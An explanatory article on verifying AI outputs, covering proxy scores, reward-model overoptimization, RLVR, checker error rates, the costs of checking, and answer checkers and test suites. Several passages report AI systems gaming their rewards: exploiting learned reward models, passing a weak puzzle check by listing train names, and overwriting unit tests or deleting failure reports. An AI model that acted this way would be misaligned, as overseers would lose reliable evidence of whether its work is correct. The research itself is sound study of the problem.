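# Verifying AI outputs: checks against ground truth, audits and their limits

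## What verifying an output means, and how it differs from scoring

Verifying an AI system's output means checking it against the ground truth, which is the set of facts that make it right or wrong. Examples are the correct total of a sum, what a program does when it runs, and what the trials behind a summary found. Scoring instead estimates how good an output is, and the score usually comes from another model. A reward model, for instance, learns from human preferences to predict how good people would find an output. An LLM judge is a large language model asked to decide whether another model's output is right or good. A proxy score is any number that correlates with correctness but does not establish it.

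Developers use both verdicts and scores to measure models and to train them by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces many outputs, each output is given a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that got more reward. A mistaken reward therefore changes the model, and much of the research on verification comes from people who were trying to get rewards right.

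### A maths answer, a program and a research summary

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems with worked solutions. In one of their three sample problems, Tina brings 36 sodas to a party of six. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. How many are left? A reward model reads the question and a model's solution and returns a number, perhaps 2.7, which tends to be higher for solutions that resemble good ones. Verifying the answer means doing the sum, or comparing the model's final number with an answer key. The guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 sodas, so 14 are left. The printed solution gives 11, because it adds a stray 3 to the total. An answer key is only somebody's record of the ground truth, and this record is wrong. (Cobbe and colleagues estimate that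 fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors.)

One programming exercise that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI prints among its training examples is to write a class called Dictionary that stores words with their definitions and returns a fixed message when a word is missing. A judge can read the code and remark that it looks clean and sensible. Verifying the code means running it to add "Apple", look up "Apple" and "Banana", and compare the results with the exercise's requirements. The exercise doesn't state whether "apple" and "Apple" count as the same word, and no test can settle that until someone writes it into the specification, the precise statement of what an output must satisfy.

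A research summary is harder to verify. Suppose a model writes two pages on the trials of a blood-pressure drug. A judge can rate the summary for clarity and apparent accuracy in seconds. To verify it, a person has to split it into claims, open every trial it cites and compare the numbers. Even if every claim is correct, the summary may have left out the one trial that found no effect, and the person would have to search the literature to find that out. There may also be no fact that settles whether a sentence such as "the evidence is promising" is true.

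Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, write the contrast as two functions. An ordinary reward model computes a reward R(q, r) from the question q and the response r, while a reference-based system computes R(q, gt, r), which also uses the ground-truth answer gt. A language model may do the judging in either case. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules or test cases where an answer has a set form, a model that compares the response with a reference answer where the answer is free text, and a model that scores the response without a reference where no definite answer exists, as in creative writing.

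A verdict also differs from a score in that it concerns one output at a time and is either right or wrong. Reward models use different scales, so, as Yan and colleagues explain, benchmarks usually test them by checking whether the better of two responses gets the higher score. A reward model can pass that test even when both responses are wrong.

### Where ground truth comes from

Sometimes a person already has the correct answer, as with an exam key. Running a program shows what it does on a given input. A proof settles whether a mathematical statement is true, and a computer can check every step if the proof is in a formal language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the ways to check an output that need no human at the time of checking: symbolic algebra, unit tests (short programs that run code and compare the result with the expected one), proof checkers, database lookups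 and the outcomes of games.

Other ways of verifying an output take longer. To check a predicted melting point for a new compound, a chemist has to make the compound and measure it. Checking a forecast means waiting to see what happens. Experts have to examine much of the rest. For example, an accountant goes through a set of accounts, or a historian reads the documents behind a claim. But experts can overlook things, and two competent experts can reach opposite conclusions about the same page.

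What counts as "right" is partly a choice, and somebody has to make it before any of these sources is useful. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the example of a model that reaches a correct final answer by faulty steps. Its output is right if the user wants the number but wrong if the user wants valid reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by the final answer alone, and they acknowledge that some solutions with flawed reasoning were therefore labelled correct.

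### Checks, audits and their errors

A check is any procedure that labels an output right or wrong, whether a program, a person or a model runs it. It can err by labeling a wrong output right or a right output wrong.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The check accepts it** | correct acceptance | false positive |
| **The check rejects it** | false negative | correct rejection |

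In the soda problem, a check against the faulty key rejects the correct answer, 14, which is a false negative, and accepts the wrong answer, 11, which is a false positive.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Users often want to know the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how many outputs were right to begin with. For example, a check might have a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 5 percent. If 800 of 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts 760 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so less than 3 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong. If only 200 are right, it accepts 190 right ones and 80 wrong ones, so almost 30 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong.

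Coverage can mean the share of outputs that a check examines, or the share of possible kinds of error that it looks for. A check can have high coverage in one sense and low coverage in the other. For example, a spelling checker may run on all of a model's summaries and still examine almost nothing that matters about them.

An audit is a careful check by the best means available, and people treat its verdict as ground truth because they have nothing better to compare it with. A complete audit covers every output in a set, or every claim or step in a single output. A sample audit covers randomly chosen outputs to estimate a property of the whole set.

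Audits are necessary because a check's own record cannot reveal its false positives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for training. Suppose every output that the check accepts is right in one world, but some of those outputs are wrong in another. The check is the same program in both worlds and returns the same verdicts, so the log of outputs and verdicts is also the same. Any alarm computed from that log must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. Detecting the false positives requires information from outside the check, not more of its verdicts. The paper defines an audit as a step that provides this information by revealing the true label of an output.

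### Why scores fail under selection

A proxy score can be accurate on average and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose outputs. Suppose a model writes a hundred answers to one question and a reward model scores them all. Each score reflects the answer's real quality plus some error, which raises some scores and lowers others. The top-scoring answer probably owes its rank to both quality and upward error. Choosing the highest score therefore favors answers that the score overrates, and the overrating tends to grow with the number of candidates. Training on the score has the same effect, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether their scores came from quality or error.

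Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put the simplest case into a formula. Let the score be the true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed around zero. An output with score s then has an expected quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and noise vary equally, an output that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality only 1.5 points above average. Choosing by score still improves quality in this case, but by less than the difference in scores.

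Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They called it a "verifier", but its output is a proxy score in the sense used here. They sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which suggested to them that a wider search finds incorrect solutions that the model scores highly.

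Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically. Because human labels are expensive, they used ratings from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and called these the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences and optimized against those. The gold score rose and later fell. When they picked the best of n outputs, it followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the selection has moved the outputs from the original model's (d is the square root of the KL divergence). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. They point out that independent normal noise cannot produce such a fall, so the small reward models must have had errors of some other kind. The experiment shows the small models' scores diverging from a larger model's, and the final comparison didn't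 include human preferences.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar curve in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or marking scores down as a precaution, can soften the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the role of preference data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Once K passes log M, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40 percent.

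### From reward models to checks

Developers could drop the reward model where answers were checkable. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is 10 if a response passes a check and 0 if it fails, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The check for maths problems extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. If an instruction has a formal constraint, such as a required keyword, a small program tests whether the response meets it. The training set had about 30,000 prompts.

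*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made the method common. DeepSeek-AI trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on maths, coding and logic, rewarding only correct results and use of the required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. It did use them for general requests, where it had no answer to compare with, and recorded a clear case of this exploitation, in which the helpfulness reward rose during training while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

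### When a check is itself a proxy

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the absence of reward-model error as the advantage of RLVR, but notes that a response can still pass the check without being correct. This exception is large because most checks test only part of what people want. A program that looks for a required keyword, for example, does not examine whether the rest of the response makes sense. When the *Tulu 3* developers weakened the penalty for drifting, they got a model that satisfied such constraints and, in their words, "does not output meaningful content". The selection argument applies to these checks as it does to scores. Training favours whatever passes, whether or not it is right, so a model can exploit a false positive if it can learn to produce it at will.

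Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, isolated the effect of an incomplete check. Their puzzles describe a set of eastbound and westbound trains and ask for a rule that separates them, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The original check tested only whether the proposed rule gave each listed train its correct direction, and several models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) passed by listing the eastbound trains by name. Helff and colleagues then built a stricter check that renames the trains before applying the rule, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still passes. They trained two copies of one model, identical except for the check that gave the reward. The copy trained with the original check came to earn more reward than the stricter check would have given it, and this gap kept widening. The gap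 stayed near zero for the copy trained with the stricter check. The evidence covers a single family of logic puzzles, but it ties the behaviour to what the original check did not test.

A check is also limited by who can influence it. Gupta and Joshi trace errors to the reference answers, the step that extracts an answer from a response, the check itself, and any access that lets the model alter the check or its surroundings. Helff and colleagues cite cases in which models used such access to overwrite unit tests or delete the lines that would have reported a failure.

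Verification is therefore a matter of degree. The two printed examples in the Dictionary exercise test only two lookups, so a program that contained nothing but those two replies would pass. A thousand random sequences of additions and lookups would test far more of what the class should do. Neither test shows much if the model that wrote the class can also edit the test file.

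## Choosing a check: what it costs and when it is worth doing

No check covers every possible error in an output, so whoever relies on the output first has to decide what must be true of it. Each requirement has its own possible checks, which differ in price, time and required expertise. A model's two-page summary of the trials of a blood-pressure drug is again a useful example.

| What must be true | A check that could establish it | What the check takes |
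|---|---|---|
| Every cited trial exists | Look up each trial in a register | Seconds per trial, no expertise |
| The figures match the trials | Open each trial and compare | Minutes per figure, someone who can read trial results |
| No relevant trial is missing | Repeat the literature search | Days, a trained searcher |
| The benefit lasts ten years | Follow patients for ten years | A research team and a decade |

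A student who wants an overview might only need to know that the trials are real and the figures are correct. A committee that sets prescribing rules also needs to know that no trial is missing. It can't wait ten years for the last check, so it has to decide without it.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Checking often takes far less work than doing the task. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, a researcher may have to search hundreds of websites to answer a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, but can look up a proposed answer directly. Wei also points to Instagram, whose code took a team of engineers years to write, though a layperson can quickly see whether the site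 works. That check covers only what a layperson can see, such as whether the photos load, and not whether the site stores passwords safely.

For other tasks, checking an answer saves little time over producing it. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay can even take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

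Preparation can make checking faster. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests replaces reading the code. If an engineer spends ten hours writing tests that catch the same errors as half an hour of reading per program, the tests save time overall after twenty programs. Sometimes preparation removes only part of the work. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous ones settles most answers, but an obscure name still needs research.

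Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions, tests them and improves the best, worked on problems of this kind.

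As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we can't tell how much verifiability itself contributed to that success. The condition that a check's verdicts track the quality of the answers also matters more than its place in a list suggests. The train puzzles described earlier had a fast check that could run on any number of answers, but models learned to pass it by listing names.

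### A program that halts

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued that people generalise too far from tasks like sudoku, where checking a solution is easier than finding one. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are slow to solve (the conjecture P ≠ NP). The conjecture only covers problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't show that checking is easier in general.

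Wentworth's counterexample is a task where a solution is easy to produce but impossible, in general, to check. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. One line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that people who delegate work don't have to judge every possible program. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. It halts only if those axioms are inconsistent, which the recipient can't determine by reading the code, but the recipient can send it back and ask for another.

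Wentworth and Christiano are both right about this example, because they have different checkers in mind. A person who commissions a program can accept only programs without loops and without functions that call themselves. All such programs halt, and a reader can apply the rule in seconds. The rule also rejects many programs that halt, but that matters little when the producer can easily write another. An investigator who has to judge software that a company already runs can't ask for a simpler version. The commissioner's advantage also shrinks as the request gets harder, because if every program that does the job is intricate, a strict rule rejects them all.

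Wentworth also worried about producers that, in effect, search for outputs that fool the checker. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every flaw. Christiano answered that by the same standard nobody could write a flawless paper either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a flaw. AI can also help search for flaws. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but someone who finds one can demonstrate it by breaking in. Wentworth took little comfort from the lack of known flaws that can't be confirmed this way, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws. Another reader objected that confirming reported flaws never shows that none remain.

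In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that much of the difference between his and Christiano's views of AI comes from disagreement about whether verification is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a great deal to AI, but Wentworth doubts that it is. Neither offered measurements. The difficulty probably varies by task, and it also depends on what the producer has to hand over. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone who receives only the product has no comparably quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, the recipient can confirm this quickly by multiplying them and testing that each is prime.

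### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the probability that a check catches the error if there is one, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* the cost of the check. Without the check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. The check is therefore worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

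If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and each caught error saves $1,000, a check that catches 80 percent of errors is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 per output. This limit is much lower when errors are rare.

| Error probability | Chance of catching the error | Loss avoided | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | $1,000 | $40 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | $1,000 | $0.80 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | $1,000,000 | $800 |
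| 0.1% | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $50 |

An error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs can justify an expensive check, but only if the error would cost enough and the check is good at catching it. *p* is also hard to estimate when errors are rare. If the million-dollar error happens once in 10,000 outputs instead of once in 1,000, the $800 limit falls to $80, and an auditor would have to sample thousands of outputs to tell those two rates apart.

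The simple rule leaves out what happens after a check finds an error. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who then has to redo the task, at some cost, and may fail again. Suppose that in the $40 example redoing the task costs $200 and succeeds nine times in ten. Catching an error is then worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $200 = $700, and the limit falls to $28. False alarms lower it further. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automated code reviewer at OpenAI and weigh the value of a bug report against the human effort of confirming it and the damage from wrong reports. If the check in the example also rejects 5 percent of right outputs, at $50 each time, the limit drops by another 0.95 × 0.05 × $50, to just under $26.

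The person who checks may also bear only part of the loss from an error. If an error costs an employer $1,000 and the employee responsible $100, the original figures justify $40 of checking for the employer but only $4 for the employee. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their model, AI can leave an employer worse off for this reason, even when nobody misjudges anything. Workers can also switch abruptly from checking to not checking at all because of small differences in how well they detect errors.

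Factories have long had a similar rule for incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that the statistician W. Edwards Deming set out conditions under which the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. The formula above shows why, since outputs with the same *p*, *d*, *L* and *c* all get the same decision. Checking only some outputs saves money when the user can tell which ones are riskier, costlier if wrong or cheaper to check.

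Checks can also be more or less thorough. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considers a worker who checks a draft for *V* minutes and finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Each extra minute is less likely to reveal the error than the one before, so the worker should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save only a minute later. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and missing one loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10 percent and less than a minute at 1 percent.

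In both cases, about 0.85 percent of the finished drafts still contain an error. A better model therefore saves this worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until the model is so reliable that the worker should stop checking. Lijo shows that this result depends on the assumed formula for finding errors and fails for other formulas. A more general result is that a worker who overrates the model checks less and lets more errors through. With the original formula and a 10 percent error rate, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per draft, including later losses from missed errors, compared with 7 minutes for one who believes they are ten times more common.

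### What review costs in practice

The best measurements for professional work come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for which experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. On a set of 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes ($361 at typical wages) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to assess a model's attempt, or about a quarter as long. The experts reported the task times themselves, though other professionals reviewed them.

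GPT-5 finished these tasks 90 times faster than the experts, for less than a dollar each, but graders preferred its work to the human's only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviews each attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the model's version isn't better, the speedup shrinks to 1.12, or to 1.39 if the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of comparisons, trying the model first made the expert slower. Lijo calculates that even if every GPT-5 draft were acceptable, review alone would hold the speedup to about 3.6, which is the expert's time divided by the sum of the review time and the model's time, or 404 / (109 + 4.5).

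These ratios leave out the damage from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade GPT-5's losing attempts, the experts rated about 3 percent of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Such errors are rare, but they can outweigh the other terms in the cost rule.

Much of the checking in software happens when a programmer proposes a change to shared code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a service in which several AI agents review each change, taking about 20 minutes on average. TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content* gives the usual price as $15 to $25. Suppose a change has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious bug, and a $20 review catches half of all such bugs. By the cost rule, the review is worth buying if the bug would cost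 more than $2,000. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms. The chance of catching a bug, which is also needed to apply the rule, remains unknown.

AI-written code often has no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests by AI agents in popular code repositories and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Only agents had reviewed 59 percent of the rest. Maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share of unexamined changes is probably lower. Code written by people also goes unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects merged an average of 34.5 percent of agents' pull requests without human review, compared with 30.5 percent of people's.

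The evidence on effort is mixed. The same study found that agents' changes spent less time in review and drew less discussion per line. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code. Effort also varies widely between changes and is partly predictable. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used features such as file types and the size of the change to rank 33,707 agent-written pull requests by expected review effort. The top 20 percent contained 69 percent of those that turned out to need a lot of work. This ranking helps a maintainer plan review time, but a change that needs little discussion can still be wrong.

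### When doing gets cheaper faster than checking

If generating an output takes far fewer resources than verifying it, the amount of useful work is limited by how much checking can be done. *NOVA* (2026) derives that, in that case, the rate of discovery for AI systems that search for new knowledge depends mainly on how many candidates they can verify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to the whole economy.

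In their model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is

wage × feedback delay / experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an output was right, which is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment. Experience refers to the human verifier's experience. A firm automates a task when that costs less than the human wage, and it verifies the result when the cost of verification is within a budget. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms may deploy AI there anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear some of the losses.

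More computing power makes it possible to automate more tasks, but it doesn't increase human experience, which may even decline. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs may later lack people who can check the results. If experience halves while wages stay the same, then under the formula, the cost of every verification doubles. Checks by experts can also become more expensive as the experts improve, if their wages rise faster than their speed.

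Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. The core model takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that enough computing power can automate every task. It treats the feedback delay as a cost, even if the expert spends only minutes on the review, because the expert remains answerable until the outcome is known. It also counts a check as execution, not verification, once a unit test or similar tool can perform it. Human verification therefore includes only the checks that nobody has automated yet, so it is bound to look resistant to automation. The kind of preparation Wei describes can shorten the feedback delay, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that do this.

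The paper doesn't measure either cost curve. Its evidence comes from other people's research and from past failures, such as the property company Zillow's losses in 2021, when its pricing algorithm overvalued houses. One study it cites found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the paper's account of lost training, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check. OpenAI's figures of less than a dollar to generate a deliverable and $86 to review it support the claim that checking is now the larger expense, but they come from a single period and can't show whether the gap is widening.

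AI can do some of the checking, and this gets cheaper as the cost of computing falls. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects documents to come with checklists showing, for example, that Claude, Gemini and GPT have each confirmed the facts and the logic. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that did the work. Their model includes a large penalty for this, but they do not estimate its size. In the cost rule, such a checker lowers *c* but may also lower *d*. If it catches 80 percent of people's errors but only 20 percent of a similar model's, the $40 limit falls to $10 for the similar model's work.

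OpenAI's code reviewer offers some evidence of how well a model can check its own code, because the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model. Authors changed their code after 53 percent of its comments on human-written changes and 46 percent of its comments on changes written entirely by the generator. The reviewer used a small fraction of the generator's computation and still found many known serious bugs, though fewer in AI-written code than in human code. The drop looks modest, but Trębacz and colleagues took the known bugs from the confirmed reports of an earlier AI reviewer, so their test couldn't reveal bugs that such models tend to miss.

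An AI checker can also miss errors because it decides not to look for them. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs by another model, some with a wrong figure planted in them. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking a whole brief took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5 percent (27/600) of briefs were wrong. When told the true error rate, the reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near 4.5 percent. Lijo then told it that 3 percent of briefs were wrong when the true figure was 30 percent. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and missed wrong figures in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure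 every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the missed errors in this experiment came from checks it had decided were not worth the time.

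## Checking answers and code against answer keys and tests

Checking an output against an existing answer key or test suite takes almost no effort, so developers check every output this way, in both benchmarks and training. People rarely look at the individual verdicts. Both methods produce some wrong verdicts, and their errors tend to go in opposite directions.

### How an answer checker works

Suppose the answer key for a probability question gives 1/2, and a model ends its solution with "the probability is 0.50." A person sees at once that the two agree, but a program needs three steps to check it.

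The grading program first extracts the final answer from the solution. The model is usually prompted to put its answer inside a marked box, and the program reads the last box. If there is no box, the program may look for the last number in the text or reject the response. Gupta and Joshi report that the extraction rule alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

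The program then normalizes the answer, which means rewriting it in a standard form. It removes spaces, currency signs and the final full stop, and it may turn a typeset fraction into a plain "1/2".

Finally, it compares the result with the key. A simple checker accepts only identical strings, so it rejects 0.50. A more elaborate one also converts both answers to numbers and accepts a close match. If that fails, it uses an algebra program, which can recognize (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 as the same expression.

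A checker's numerical tolerance can let wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that allowed a relative difference of 0.01 percent. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, where an error of one is at most 0.01 percent. That tolerance suits physical measurements but not counts, such as the number of ways to seat some guests, where an answer that is off by one is wrong.

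### Right answers that checkers reject

The three other checkers in Xin's test rejected every answer that was off by one, and rule-based maths checkers in general seldom accept a wrong answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three popular checkers on answers from a strong open model. More than 99 percent of the answers they accepted were right. But on average they accepted only 86 percent of the right answers, and 78 percent on a harder set of problems. On general science questions, one checker accepted 47 percent of the right answers. GPT-4o labeled the answers for this comparison, and its labels closely matched people's on 1,000 examples.

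The checkers also missed more right answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve complex problems that weaker ones can't, and that the rules often misjudge the answers to those problems. A benchmark that uses such a checker therefore underestimates the best models most.

Other measurements show errors in the same direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers to 500 MATH problems and accepted no wrong ones. Accuracy also varies widely with the type of answer. Yan and colleagues tested Math-Verify, a widely used checker, on responses that people had labelled, half of them right. Its accuracy was 85.6 percent on numerical answers, 75.6 percent on algebraic expressions, 55 percent on multiple-choice answers and 51.6 percent on answers in words, compared with 50 percent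 for random guessing.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models considered 87,000 of them (38.5 percent) right, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. This often-repeated figure is a share of the rejected responses, but it is easy to misread because the paper's abstract calls it a share of "model-generated responses". The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. For example, if a checker accepts 700 right answers and rejects 300 answers, of which 38.5 percent are right, it has rejected about 115 of 815 right answers, or 14 percent. That is the same as the average false-negative rate that Huang and colleagues found.

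Most of the wrongly rejected answers had words in the response or the key that the rules couldn't match. The second most common cause was formatting, and the third was differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

Xin measured the formatting problem separately by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning and seeing whether each checker still accepted them. Any rejection is a mistake, so nobody has to label anything. Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers and scored each checker on the kinds it is meant to handle. Some changes did alter the meaning, to test for false positives, but this table covers only the equivalent rewrites.

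| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main reason for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules from DeepSeek's maths work | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation, then fractions against decimals |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Returned no verdict |
| Math-Verify, reading typeset maths | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation |

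The last two rows are for the same software with different settings, which gave different results on about half of the rewrites. In the typeset setting, spacing and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause one.

These percentages don't measure how often the checkers reject right answers in practice, because models add stray full stops and line breaks less often than Xin's rewrites do. About 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial, but leaving them out gave a similar spread, from 57.5 to 88.3 percent. The test still shows that a score on a maths benchmark depends partly on the checker's settings, which publications rarely state.

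### When the key is wrong

Even a perfect comparison with an answer key is no help if the key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi collect several estimates of how common such errors are. They cite *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for an error rate of about 20 percent in PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on the steps of maths solutions. Zhu and Kang found annotation errors in 62 percent of a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

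Zhu and Kang also ran into the problem by accident. They wanted wrong labels for an experiment and used a model's answers that had been marked wrong. But 16.4 percent of those answers were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

A wrong answer key does more damage than an overly strict comparison rule. The strict rule still accepts right answers written in the expected form, but a wrong key, like the one in the soda problem, rejects every right answer, and a model can pass only by giving the same wrong answer.

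### How a test suite works

Many different programs can do the same job, so a test suite runs a program instead of comparing its text with a reference solution.

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind for larger software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each task starts from a bug report that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model can't see:

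- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once somebody has fixed the bug;
- tests that pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which show whether the patch has broken something else.

The patch counts as a solution only if all of them pass.

One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is 289, n is 5 and p is 17, 0 is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, but the old function left it out. A test in the first group can call the function with these numbers and check that the result includes 0, and a test in the second group can call it with numbers that it already handled correctly.

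The first group of tests determines whether the patch solved the problem. The developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix and had no reason to anticipate every other one. The tests can therefore pass a wrong patch because they check too little, or fail a correct one because they require details that the report never mentioned.

### Wrong programs that pass

Early benchmarks had few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* used a language model and automatic variation of inputs to generate about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval. According to Gupta and Joshi, the added tests cut models' pass rates by up to 28.9 percent.

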